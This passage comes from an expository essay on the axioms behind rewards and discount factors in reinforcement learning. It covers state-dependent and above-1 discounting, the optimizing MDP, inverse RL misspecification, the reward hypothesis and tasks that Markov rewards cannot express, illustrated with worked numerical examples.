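This is a weighted average of staying forever and following the plan immediately, where γ is the weight on the plan. On the middle path, the weighted average of 0 and 80 must equal 70, so γ = 0.875. On the high path, the weighted average of 50 and 70 must equal 60, so γ = 0.5. No single γ satisfies both equations. Changing the utility scale doesn't help, because stretching or shifting all the numbers leaves the weights unchanged.

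The preferences nevertheless satisfy every axiom. The following rewards and discount factors reproduce all the utilities in the first table.

| Action | Reward | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

For example, jumping down twice from the high path is worth −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. All the discount factors are below 1, so outcomes matter less the further away they are, and horizon continuity holds.

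Pitis also proves that the value function of any MDP with bounded rewards and a fixed γ below 1 satisfies the axioms. Fixed discounting is therefore one of many preferences the axioms permit, and deriving it requires another axiom. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adds one called Fixed Discount Indifference, which requires the same discount in every case. It is modeled on an axiom by Bowling and colleagues that lets the discount vary from one transition to the next. In the cliff example, the extra axiom would require the agent to be indifferent between delaying a plan by one step and a gamble between following the plan now and staying put forever, with the odds of the gamble always the same. It is hard to see why a rational agent would have to feel the same way about a delay on a pleasant path as on a dull one.

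Someone who wants to keep γ = 0.9 could argue that the three states are too coarse, and add to the state a running product of the ratios Γ/0.9. We then multiply every reward by the current product, which is itself multiplied by 5/9 at each step on the high path. An agent that stays on that path receives 25, 13.9, 7.7 and so on, and these rewards, discounted at γ = 0.9, add up to the correct value of 50. This reproduces the agent's ranking of plans from any given starting point. But the rewards now depend on the past, although the agent's preferences don't, and two routes to the same original state can produce different utilities for what follows.

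### Discount factors above 1

The derivation requires Γ to be positive but does not require it to be below 1. If Γ is 1.2, a utility gap of 10 between two continuations becomes a gap of 12 between the plans that lead to them.

To show that this can be consistent with the axioms, Pitis changes the high path so that every attempt to stay on it has an even chance of ending in a slide to the middle. He keeps the reward of 25 but sets Γ to 1.2. Consider an agent that keeps trying to stay high and jumps to the low path as soon as it slides. Its utility X must satisfy

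X = 25 + 1.2 × (½X + ½ × 80),

so X = 182.5. If the agent never slid, its discounted rewards would be 25, 30, 36 and so on, and their sum would grow without limit. But its chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, so the expected contribution of each step is only 0.6 times that of the one before.

In general, the discount factors must reduce the weight on the future on average over a long enough stretch. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, use a similar condition called eventual discounting, which requires that, for some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n discount factors be below 1 from every starting point. In their model, outside events determine the discount factor. If it is 1.02 a quarter of the time and 0.95 otherwise, independently at each date, its mean is 0.9675, so the condition holds. They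 prove that under this condition an optimal policy exists and the usual methods of computing it still work.

Economists use such factors in practice. Stachurski and Zhang cite a study of government spending by Christiano and colleagues in which a temporary shock raises the discount factor to 1.02. People then want to save so much that the central bank would have to push interest rates below zero, which it can't do. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) covers discount factors that depend on the agent's action and the current and next states, and also obtains optimality results without requiring every factor to be below 1.

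An older argument seems to rule out such factors. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, started from preferences over lotteries of infinite consumption streams. He assumed that what an agent has already consumed doesn't affect its attitude to future risks, and that its ranking of two random streams stays the same if both start a period later, after some fixed amount of consumption. From these and a continuity assumption, he derived

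U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y),

where c is consumption now and y is the stream that follows. This is the same recursion, with v as the reward and B as the discount factor, but Epstein could also prove that B is always below 1.

Epstein proves that B can't exceed 1 by putting the same consumption before a stream many times. Suppose B(c) = 1.2 and the agent prefers stream y to stream y′ by one unit of utility. If it has to consume c once before either stream begins, the gap grows to 1.2. After ten repetitions it is about 6, and after fifty it is about 9,100. More repetitions would make the gap as large as we like, but Epstein's utilities are bounded, because a continuous function on his set of streams has a highest and a lowest value. A separate argument rules out B(c) = 1. Epstein found it intriguing that considering risk strengthens the case for impatience, since earlier work on streams without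 risk had established impatience only for some of them.

Pitis describes a similar argument by Meyer from 1976. Both Meyer and Epstein start from preferences over trajectories, and assume that the agent can rank any of them and that their utilities are bounded. Pitis instead derives the utilities of trajectories from those of prospects, and for some trajectories the sum of discounted rewards may not converge. On the slippery cliff, the trajectory that stays high forever has no finite utility, but it has probability zero, so every prospect still has a finite utility.

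He adds that the argument would fail even if we required all plausible trajectories to have bounded utilities, because the trajectory it relies on may be impossible. A chess player can't move a pawn to e4 on every turn, so there is no reason to evaluate an endless series of such moves. If an action can't be repeated indefinitely, a discount factor above 1 for that action need not give any possible trajectory unbounded utility.

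The chess example answers the argument more fully than the slippery cliff does. An agent on the cliff could stay high for any number of steps and then slide. Each of these trajectories is possible, and their utilities have no upper limit. So someone who thinks the utility of any possible course of events must be bounded can accept Pitis's point about chess and still reject his cliff example.

The slippery cliff also shows that whether a discount factor above 1 gives finite utility depends on the environment. The utility is finite only because the agent slides often enough. If the chance of a slide fell from one in two to one in six, the expected contribution of each step would stop shrinking, since 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, and the utility of trying to stay high would become infinite. The same rewards and discount factors would then violate horizon continuity. Pitis can accept this because his axioms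 apply to prospects in a given environment, but it is more of a problem for a designer who wants to use one goal in many environments. Bowling and colleagues, who define goals without reference to an environment, allow discount factors only from 0 to 1.

### The optimizing MDP

Most reinforcement learning software assumes a fixed discount factor. Pitis shows that an agent with varying discount factors can still be given an ordinary MDP that leads to the right optimal behaviour. Let U*(s) be the utility of acting optimally from state s, and U*(s, a) the utility of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, define the reward as

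R̂(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)].

The reward for taking an action in a state is the optimal utility of that state and action minus the discounted optimal utility of what follows. In the resulting "optimizing MDP", the optimal value of every state-action pair equals its true optimal utility, so the agent's optimal policy is also optimal in the MDP. For each discount factor γ, only this reward function has this property.

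On the original cliff, the optimal utilities are 100 on the low path, 80 on the middle path and 70 on the high path. With γ = 0.9, the reward is −2 for staying on the middle path (70 − 0.9 × 80) and −3 for staying on the high path (60 − 0.9 × 70). The table compares true utilities with values in this MDP.

| Start | Plan | True utility | Value in the optimizing MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle path | Jump down now | 80 | 80 |
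| Middle path | Stay one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path | Stay forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path | Jump down twice in a row | 70 | 70 |
| High path | Stay one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path | Stay forever | 50 | −30 |
| High path | Jump to the middle, then stay forever | −2 | −20 |

The values are exact for plans that become optimal after one step, but can be badly wrong for plans that never do. In the last two rows, the true preference is to stay on the high path, by 50 to −2, but the MDP reverses this ranking.

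This reversal does not depend on γ. The reward for staying on the middle path is 70 − 80γ and the reward for staying on the high path is 60 − 70γ, a difference of 10(1 − γ). Receiving that difference at every step forever is worth 10, whatever γ is. Jumping from the high path to the middle one also has a reward of 70 − 80γ, so in the MDP, jumping down and staying there is worth 10 more than staying on the high path.

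Suppose a half-trained robot on the high path has not yet learned to jump from the middle path to the low one. It can stay where it is or jump to the middle path, where it will get stuck. If its designers trained it on the optimizing MDP, it jumps and loses 52 units of true utility. A fully trained robot would not face this problem, because it would go straight to the low path. But Pitis points out that an agent may never find its optimal policy, and that human preferences may be so complicated that no agent ever will, in which case the ranking of imperfect policies is what matters.

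One might hope that an agent that gets closer to the optimum in the MDP at least tends to do better by its true preferences. Pitis derives an exact relation between the two shortfalls for any finite set of states. For a policy that stays in one state forever, it reduces to

U* − U = (1 − γ)/(1 − Γ) × (V* − V),

where V is the policy's value in the MDP and V* the optimal value. Staying on the high path and staying on the middle path both fall 100 short of the optimum in the MDP. But the multiplier is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 on the high path and 0.1/0.125 = 0.8 on the middle one, so the true shortfalls are 20 and 80. Reducing the shortfall to zero always removes the error, but reducing it partway by switching to another policy can make things worse.

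The same limit appears in other work. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows how to rebuild a reward function for a new discount factor so that the same policies remain optimal, but notes that the ranking of the other policies may change. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses a similar construction in its proofs, where only the optimal policies matter.

It also affects inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The optimizing MDP guarantees that some reward function explains any optimal behaviour that satisfies the axioms, whatever γ the program assumes. So a program given only optimal behaviour can infer a reward function that explains it perfectly but ranks mistakes wrongly.

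A reward function inferred with one discount factor is also unsafe to use with another. On the cliff, the optimizing MDP for γ = 0.9 gives rewards of 10 for staying low, −10 for jumping there from the middle, and −2 for staying in the middle. With the same rewards and γ = 0.3, jumping from the middle is worth −5.7 and staying in the middle forever is worth −2.9, so the agent stays. From the high path, its best policy becomes jumping to the middle and staying there, which has the lowest true utility of any plan in the table.

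*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this problem is general. For any function Φ of states, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition doesn't change the ranking of policies from a given starting state, because over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel except for −Φ at that state. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), this is one of only three kinds of change to a reward function that preserve the ranking of policies. Behaviour therefore can't reveal Φ. But the terms cancel only at the γ used to construct them, so with another discount factor an arbitrary Φ can change which policy is best. In the worst case, the resulting error is as large as the paper's measure allows, even if the two discount factors are almost equal.

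The direct remedy is to give the agent both functions, R and Γ, instead of representing its preferences with a single γ. Martha White had already proposed in 2017, for practical reasons, that designers specify tasks with a discount factor for each transition, though her analysis keeps these factors at or below 1. Pitis also suggests dividing a complicated task into goals, so that the agent chooses a goal and then uses a separate MDP to pursue it. This helps only if the designer can rank the goals correctly, including the bad ones.

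Specifying Γ by hand is difficult because small errors accumulate. An agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a utility of 100 if Γ is 0.990 and about 111 if it is 0.991. The right Γ also depends on the length of a step, since a factor of 0.81 per day is a factor of 0.9 per half-day. Pitis suggests asking people about discounted totals instead, such as how many visits to a state a policy is worth in the long run. For an agent that stays put on the cliff, this number is 1/(1 − Γ), which is 2 on the high path and 8 on the middle one. Multiplying these by the rewards of 25 and 0 gives the utilities of 50 and 0. He thinks such totals may be easier to elicit than discount factors, but he did not test this on people.

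## What speaks for preferences over lotteries of trajectories?

Pitis's derivation starts from preferences over prospects, and a prospect is hard to show to anyone. A finite trajectory includes only what happened, so people can film it, write it down and compare it with another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories can lead to the same affine recursion, with a reward and a discount factor for each step, as do Bowling and colleagues.

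Trajectories are also simpler mathematically. If we can number the states and actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can number the finite trajectories too. This matters because the original von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers only outcomes that we can number. We can't number all prospects, because policies can be random. Even with one state and two actions, each probability between 0 and 1 of taking the first action gives a different policy. To include infinite trajectories, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh would need a further axiom: if every outcome a lottery can produce is at least as good as M, then so is the lottery, and if every outcome is at most as good as M, then so is the lottery.

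Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach the recursion by adding one axiom to the usual four, while by their count Pitis adds two axioms and an assumption. Part of this reduction is real. The theory needs no axiom requiring the agent to ignore plans for situations that never arise, because a trajectory contains no such plans. But to compare policies that run forever, they take the limit of a trajectory's utility as the trajectory gets longer and assume that the limit exists, whereas Pitis has an axiom for this, horizon continuity.

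People can also state a goal over trajectories before they know anything about the world. Someone can want a parcel to arrive undamaged without knowing which roads are open. The open roads determine which trajectories are possible, and the agent has to work out how to achieve the goal. Bowling and colleagues think that defining a goal as a policy leaves too little need for intelligence, since the agent would only have to carry out the policy.

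### Three axioms for a day out

Suppose a tourist can hike or stroll from her hotel to a village, and then go to a concert or a film. On its own, the hike has a utility of 6, the stroll 4, the concert 10 and the film 5. These numbers don't yet determine how she ranks whole days. The table gives one possible set of utilities under each of three increasingly strict axioms, and one without any of them. (The last column also changes the hike's own utility to 4.)

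| Day | No further axiom | Memorylessness | Additivity | Path-obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, film | 8 | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Hike, concert | 3 | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Stroll, film | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Stroll, concert | 12 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms alone, each possible day is a separate outcome and can have any utility. In the first column, the tourist prefers the film after a hike and the concert after a stroll, so she has to remember how she reached the village to choose between them.

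Memorylessness rules this out. Write τ·L for the trajectory τ followed by the lottery L. For any τ that ends where L and M start, the axiom requires that

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M.

As in Pitis's derivation, it follows that u(t·L) is a positive affine transformation of u(L) for any first transition t. If doing nothing has a utility of 0, then

u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

Each transition has a reward r and a positive multiplier m. In the second column, the stroll has a multiplier of 1, but the hike is so tiring that its multiplier is 0.2. The tourist prefers the concert after either morning activity. Yet she prefers the day with the worse morning and the worse evening, which has a value of 9, to the day with the better morning and the better evening, which has a value of 8.

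Setting the utility of doing nothing to 0 also fixes the rewards, except for their units, whereas Pitis's rewards can shift when discount factors vary. But Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the same zero for every state, so the tourist must find doing nothing at the hotel as good as doing nothing in the village. This comparison between starting points is similar to those for which Pitis needs his veil of ignorance.

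Additivity is stricter. For any τ₁ and τ₂ that end where L and M start, any lotteries N and K, and any probability p, it requires that

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

if and only if the same holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Because N and K can differ, the axiom restricts how strongly the agent prefers L to M, as well as which one it prefers. Suppose a coin toss decides the tourist's day. Heads brings a stroll followed by whichever evening she picks now. Tails brings some other day, worth 4 if she picked the concert and 7 if she picked the film. With the utilities in the second column, picking the concert is worth 9 and picking the film 8. If heads brings a hike instead, the values are 6 and 7, and she picks the film. Additivity forbids this reversal.

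To see why the axiom makes every multiplier equal to 1, start with an even chance of a concert or nothing. This is obviously as good as an even chance of nothing or a concert. Now put a hike in front of the concert on one side and in front of nothing on the other. By additivity, the tourist is still indifferent:

½(hike, concert) + ½(nothing) ~ ½(hike) + ½(concert).

So the utility of the hike followed by the concert is 6 + 10 = 16, the sum of the two parts. The same argument applies to any transition and any continuation that differs in value from doing nothing.

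Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. They mention an equivalent that is easier to judge, which keeps memorylessness and adds a condition from Meyer's work of 1976. In the example, the condition requires that

½(hike, concert) + ½(stroll, film) ~ ½(hike, film) + ½(stroll, concert).

Both lotteries give the tourist even odds of each morning option and each evening option. On the left, she gets either both of her favourites or neither, and on the right she always gets exactly one. Stanca's correlation-averse investor would prefer the lottery on the right. Additivity is therefore a substantive claim about what someone wants, and is hard to defend as a requirement of rationality.

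Additivity also seems to exclude discounting, since it requires a multiplier of 1 rather than, say, 0.9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get around this by treating the discount factor as the probability that the process continues. If the process has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the expected sum of undiscounted rewards equals a discounted sum with γ = 0.9. This gives the right formula, but it treats a feature of the agent's preferences as a feature of the world.

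Path-obliviousness is the strictest of the three axioms. It lets us replace whole trajectories, including their starting states, as long as the odds over end states stay the same. If some state leads to all the others, there is then a function φ of states, the potential, such that

u(τ) = φ(end state) − φ(start state).

In the last column, φ is 0 at the hotel, 4 in the village, 9 at the cinema and 14 at the concert hall. The hike and the stroll are now equally good because both end in the village, and any round trip is worth 0. Such preferences fit chess or tennis, where only the result counts, but not figure skating.

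### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. Bowling and colleagues set out to state exactly when a sum of rewards can express a goal.

A sum of rewards can trivially represent the utility of a history if each reward can depend on the whole history so far. The reward for a step is then the amount by which it raises the utility. In the first column of the table, the concert has a reward of 3 − 6 = −3 after a hike and 12 − 4 = 8 after a stroll. But an agent would need to remember the whole history to calculate such rewards. The interesting question is when a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest transition, is enough.

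Bowling and colleagues answer it with a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It uses the idea that an agent can prefer A to B by some factor of how much it prefers C to D. The tourist prefers the concert to the film by 5 and the hike to the stroll by 2, a factor of 2.5. We can express this without mentioning utilities. A 2/7 chance of the concert and a 5/7 chance of the stroll is exactly as good to her as a 2/7 chance of the film and a 5/7 chance of the hike. Moving from the second lottery to the first gains 5 with probability 2/7 and loses 2 with probability 5/7, which cancel out. For a factor α, the general form is

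1/(1 + α) A + α/(1 + α) D ~ 1/(1 + α) B + α/(1 + α) C.

The axiom applies this to delay. For each transition t there must be a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that the agent prefers t·A to t·B by a factor of γ(t) of how much it prefers A to B, whatever A and B are:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

The tourist in the memorylessness column satisfies this with γ(hike) = 0.2. A 5/6 chance of "hike, concert" and a 1/6 chance of the film alone is worth 7.5. So is a 5/6 chance of "hike, film" and a 1/6 chance of the concert alone. If γ(t) = 1, the weights are equal, and the agent doesn't mind which of two equally likely histories gets the extra step at the start.

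The proof takes only a few lines. By the first four axioms, the agent has a utility function u, and we can set the utility of the empty history to 0. Let r(t) = u(t) and choose the empty history as B. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the axiom and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the recursion. In the other direction, the recursion implies that u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) equals r(t) for every A. It therefore has the same value for A and for B, and rearranging that equation gives back the axiom.

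A proof this short suggests that the axiom already contains most of the conclusion. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the other four axioms, it is equivalent to memorylessness if the discount factor γ(t) can be any positive number. So someone who accepts memorylessness already accepts nearly everything in the new axiom. The axiom adds an upper limit of 1 on γ(t), which excludes Pitis's slippery cliff, and it also allows γ(t) = 0, for steps after which nothing matters. Additivity is the case in which γ(t) = 1 for every transition.

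On this account, the reward hypothesis holds for exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the result under its assumptions but questions how widely it applies. It distinguishes a living thing's ultimate goal of persisting from the many goals that serve it, such as regulating acidity in a bacterium, and argues that open-ended evolution differs from pursuing a fixed objective.

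### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

One could instead describe a task by listing the acceptable policies. If only one policy is acceptable, a suitable reward is easy to write, because the agent can get 1 whenever it acts as the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked whether a designer can always find a Markov reward that makes every policy on a longer list optimal and every other policy worse. They found two kinds of task for which no such reward exists.

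In one task, the acceptable policy prescribes an action in a state that it never reaches. Suppose a guard can stay at the north gate of a park forever, and the designer accepts this only if the guard would lock the south gate if he were there. A guard who would leave the south gate open also always stays at the north gate, so both receive the same rewards. According to Bowling and colleagues, this task violates their assumption that preferences over policies follow from preferences over the histories those policies produce. Pitis's axiom on unrealizable actions also excludes it.

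The designer's wish may be reasonable, because she may doubt that the guard will stay at the north gate. But then she thinks he might reach the south gate, and the lottery over histories should include that possibility. A guard who would leave that gate open then produces a different lottery from one who would lock it.

The other kind of task involves actions that depend on each other. Suppose the guard alternates between the two gates, and the designer wants exactly one of them locked. "Lock north, open south" and "open north, lock south" are acceptable, but locking both or neither is not. Let N(lock) and N(open) be the total discounted rewards from always locking or always opening the north gate, and define S(lock) and S(open) in the same way. The acceptable policies earn

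N(lock) + S(open) and N(open) + S(lock),

while the unacceptable ones earn

N(lock) + S(lock) and N(open) + S(open).

Both pairs have the same sum, so the two acceptable policies can't each be better than both of the others. Abel and colleagues show that the example also fails if the designer ranks two-step trajectories instead of policies.

This task satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the designer could give a utility of 1 to trajectories with exactly one locked gate and 0 to the rest. But it violates temporal γ-indifference. The guard should open the south gate after locking the north gate, and lock the south gate after opening the north gate. A positive γ keeps the ranking of these two continuations the same in both cases, and γ = 0 makes them equally good, so no γ allows the ranking to reverse. The limitation therefore comes from the Markov reward, since preferences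 over lotteries of trajectories can express the task.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that two other ways of specifying goals can also rank policies this way: reward machines, which keep a limited record of the past, and linear temporal logic, which states rules about what must happen over time. But in a deterministic environment, temporal logic can only sort deterministic policies into two classes, so it can't strictly rank three or more.

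Such tasks are not rare. In another, a robot on a grid may go in any direction, as long as it always goes in the same one. Abel and colleagues also generated random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 lists for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the lists, and the share fell as the policies on a list became less alike. Random lists may not resemble what people want, so the shares are weak evidence about real tasks. A designer can check her own list with an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists.

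They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who starts from a list of policies may therefore need to know exactly which environment the agent will operate in. Bowling and colleagues instead derive their reward from preferences over histories alone, so it represents the goal in every environment.

### What remains without continuity or reward

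An agent may still have a best policy if its preferences violate some of these axioms. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study problems with a fixed number of steps. They keep completeness and transitivity, drop continuity, and weaken independence to what they call consistency. Consistency requires that if lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportions leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second.

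In one example, some trajectories carry an unacceptable risk, which we can think of as a disaster. The agent ranks every lottery without any chance of disaster above every lottery with one. It compares the safe lotteries by expected utility and the unsafe ones only by their chance of disaster. So it prefers a sure 10 to a sure 6, but if we mix each with a 50% chance of disaster, it is indifferent between the mixtures. This violates independence, because the strict preference disappears, but not consistency, because the preference does not reverse.

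Such an agent still has a deterministic optimal policy, although no reward function represents its preferences. It can plan backwards from the last step, as Kreps and Porteus's agents do, because consistency ensures that improving one branch never makes the whole plan worse.

Completeness and transitivity don't guarantee that any policy is best at every point. Suppose an agent can press a button after a coin toss. It likes pressing the button if the coin is certain to have landed heads, but dislikes pressing it in any lottery that includes tails. Before the toss, its best plan is never to press, but after heads it would rather press, so no policy is best at both points. Colaço Carr and colleagues build a similar case to show that some further condition is necessary. Consistency is such a condition, but it doesn't make the optimal policy simple, since the best action may depend on the whole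 history. An agent that remembers only some features of its history can act optimally only if, at each date, one action is best after all the possible histories it can't tell apart.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives up only continuity. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the other three axioms lead to a utility that is a list of numbers. The agent compares two lotteries by the first number and looks at the next only if there is a tie, as a dictionary orders words. With memorylessness, each event in a trajectory has a list of rewards and a matrix in place of the discount factor. The matrix lets numbers early in the list affect later ones, but not the reverse.

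They work out the case of a single disaster that is infinitely worse than anything else, so that the agent prefers any safe lottery to one with even a tiny chance of it. Two numbers are then enough. The first is the chance of avoiding the disaster, minus 1, and the second is the expected utility from safe outcomes. If u₁ and u₂ are the two numbers for what follows a safe event e that does not end the process, then the numbers for the whole sequence are

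u₁ and (1 + u₁)r(e) + γ(e)u₂.

Suppose the event has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, and what follows has a first number of −0.1, meaning a 10% chance of disaster, and a second number of 4.5. With the event included, the first number stays at −0.1 and the second becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.85. The reward is multiplied by 0.9 because it counts only in the 90% of cases that end safely.

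With discounting, a stationary deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. Constrained problems, which also violate independence, may have no such policy. Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the basic properties of optimal policies do not depend on continuity.

The drawback is that the second number matters only when two plans are exactly equally safe. The agent would choose a 99.9% chance of safety with almost no other benefit over a 99.89% chance with an enormous benefit. Where every action carries a slightly different risk, it would almost always decide on safety alone, and it would never cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such preferences suit only goals that people can't trade off, and that such goals may be uncommon.

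### From outcomes to policies

A ranking of lotteries over finite histories doesn't by itself rank policies that run forever. Bowling and colleagues therefore count one policy as at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every length beyond some point. This works even when total reward grows without limit. For example, a policy that earns 1 at every step beats one that earns 0.9 at every step plus an extra 10 at the start, because its total is higher at every length beyond 100 steps.

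The rule doesn't rank every pair of policies. Suppose there is no discounting, and one policy earns 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, while another earns 1, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 1, 3, 3, 5, 5. The higher total alternates between them forever, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. The agent's preferences over policies are therefore incomplete, even though its preferences over lotteries of histories are complete. If the agent compared long-run averages instead, the two policies would be equally good, since both earn 1 per step on average.

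In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe the rule used by Bowling and colleagues as natural but "just one choice". Comparing goals to language, they say that a reward of 7, like a string of letters, means nothing without a convention for reading it. In their account, a reward gets its meaning from the preferences over policies that it represents, and identifying those preferences requires a rule for adding up rewards and a rule for getting from outcomes to policies. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) follows a more familiar convention, ranking distributions over infinite trajectories by their expected discounted return.

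This weakens the claim that preferences over trajectories require fewer assumptions. Pitis ranks policies from the start, so he needs no such rule, but he needs axioms about how the rankings in different states fit together. Bowling and colleagues need fewer of these axioms but have to add the rule.

### How much a lottery can replace

Pitis objected to ranking single trajectories because they leave out the odds and what the agent would have done if things had gone differently. A lottery over trajectories includes the odds and what the agent would do, such as brake on ice, in any situation that has some chance of arising. This answers the objection for an agent that satisfies independence and cares only about what might happen.

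But preferences over lotteries are harder to ask about than preferences over trajectories. We can film a trajectory but not a lottery, and someone who watches two clips is still comparing single trajectories. We can instead ask what odds of getting the best trajectory rather than the worst would be as good as a given trajectory. If the axioms hold, Bowling and colleagues only need to know how good each transition is when it happens once and when it happens twice in a row. A transition worth 10 once and 15 twice has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, since 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. With ten observations and four actions, there are 40 transitions and so 80 short histories to value, whereas even a small grid has far too many policies for anyone to compare.

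Some of these histories may be impossible, however. Nobody can move the same pawn to e4 twice in a row, but a goal that makes no reference to the environment must still rank such histories. So the objection that Pitis's agent must compare prospects it never chooses between applies here too. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do better because they include only trajectories that can occur in a given environment. With additivity, they can also derive all other preferences from those over trajectories that begin in one starting state. If the hike is worth 6 and the hike followed by the concert is worth 16, the concert alone must be worth 10, so the tourist never has to compare waking up at the hotel with waking up in the village.

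Lotteries don't help an agent that cares about how possible outcomes relate to each other. Machina's mother would still have to include the coin toss in the outcome or give up the independence axiom.

A lottery also omits who or what produced the uncertainty. An agent can toss its own coin to choose between two actions, or nature can toss a coin that assigns it one of two fixed plans. If the trajectories list only states and actions, both cases can give the same lottery, and an agent with preferences over such lotteries has to be indifferent between them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* describes an agent that obeys independence when nature randomises but can place extra value on keeping its own actions random, so its preferences have to be defined over something more detailed than lotteries over trajectories.

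## Where do these derivations assume that timing does not matter?

An agent whose utility follows the affine recursion does not care when uncertainty is resolved, as long as the probabilities of trajectories stay the same. Kreps and Porteus started from similar axioms but could conclude only that utility today is some increasing function of expected utility tomorrow. The derivations by Pitis, by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and by Bowling and colleagues all conclude that this function is affine, so they must assume something that Kreps and Porteus did not. None of them lists timing neutrality as an axiom, but all of them assume it in how they define the things the agent ranks.

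### A coin before or after a step

Bowling and colleagues write t·A for a transition t followed by a lottery A over histories. By their definition, t·A is the lottery that draws a history from A and puts t in front of it. Let t be Tuesday's payment of 5, and let A and B be Wednesday payments of 10 and 0. Then

t·(½A + ½B) = ½(t·A) + ½(t·B).

Both sides of the equation are the same probability distribution over histories, although the left reads like the Late contract and the right like the Early one. The equation therefore holds whatever the agent prefers, and the agent has only one thing to rank. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also rank lotteries over finite trajectories, and they reduce every lottery over lotteries to a single lottery.

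Their proof depends on this assumption. By memorylessness, u(t·L) and u(L) rank the lotteries L in the same order. To conclude that one is a positive affine transformation of the other, we also need both to be averages over the possible results of L. This follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for u(L), but it holds for u(t·L) only because the proof treats a coin that lands after t as the same as one that lands before t.

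Memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference have different implications once we track when each lottery resolves, though they looked almost equivalent before. Memorylessness then allows u(t·L) to be any increasing function of u(L). Temporal γ-indifference still implies u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), even when A is a lottery that resolves after t, so by itself it rules out a preference about when uncertainty resolves. Someone who accepts memorylessness but has such a preference should therefore reject temporal γ-indifference.

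If the description of a trajectory includes what the agent knows, a Tuesday with the result and a Tuesday without it can have different rewards and multipliers. This allows some preferences about timing, but not those of an agent with W(v) = v², which values early news more when the possible results are further apart. In the affine recursion, the added value of knowing can depend on the average utility of what follows but not on its spread, unless the description of Tuesday also lists the possible results.

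### Policies that randomise later

Pitis's proof also assumes that timing does not matter when it treats a random policy as a lottery over prospects. Such a lottery resolves before the agent starts to act, but a random policy may not randomize until after the first action.

His axiom on unrealizable actions may support this step, since it makes the agent indifferent between policies that generate identical stochastic processes. Suppose one agent tosses a coin, takes action a, and then goes left on heads and right on tails. Another follows the same rule but takes action a before tossing the coin. The probabilities over states and actions are the same, but for one step the first agent knows where it will go and the second doesn't. The axiom makes these two cases equally good only if processes with the same probabilities count as identical, and if the axiom covers coins tossed before the policy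 starts.

In his 2023 paper, Pitis builds the assumption that timing does not matter into his notation. He represents a lottery over prospects as a lottery over starting states together with a single policy. A coin flip between two policies that start in the same state can therefore only be written as one policy that randomises as it goes.

*Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) studies a stricter test for whether two random payoffs count as the same. Two payoffs have the same adapted law if they have the same odds and the information about them arrives in the same way. To construct the adapted law, we start with the odds the agent might assign to the payoff on the last day before it arrives, then take the odds, one day earlier, of each of those possible odds, and so on back to today. The adapted law distinguishes gambles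 in much the same way as temporal lotteries do. If Pitis's axiom applied only to payoffs with the same adapted law, it would no longer make the early and late coins equivalent.

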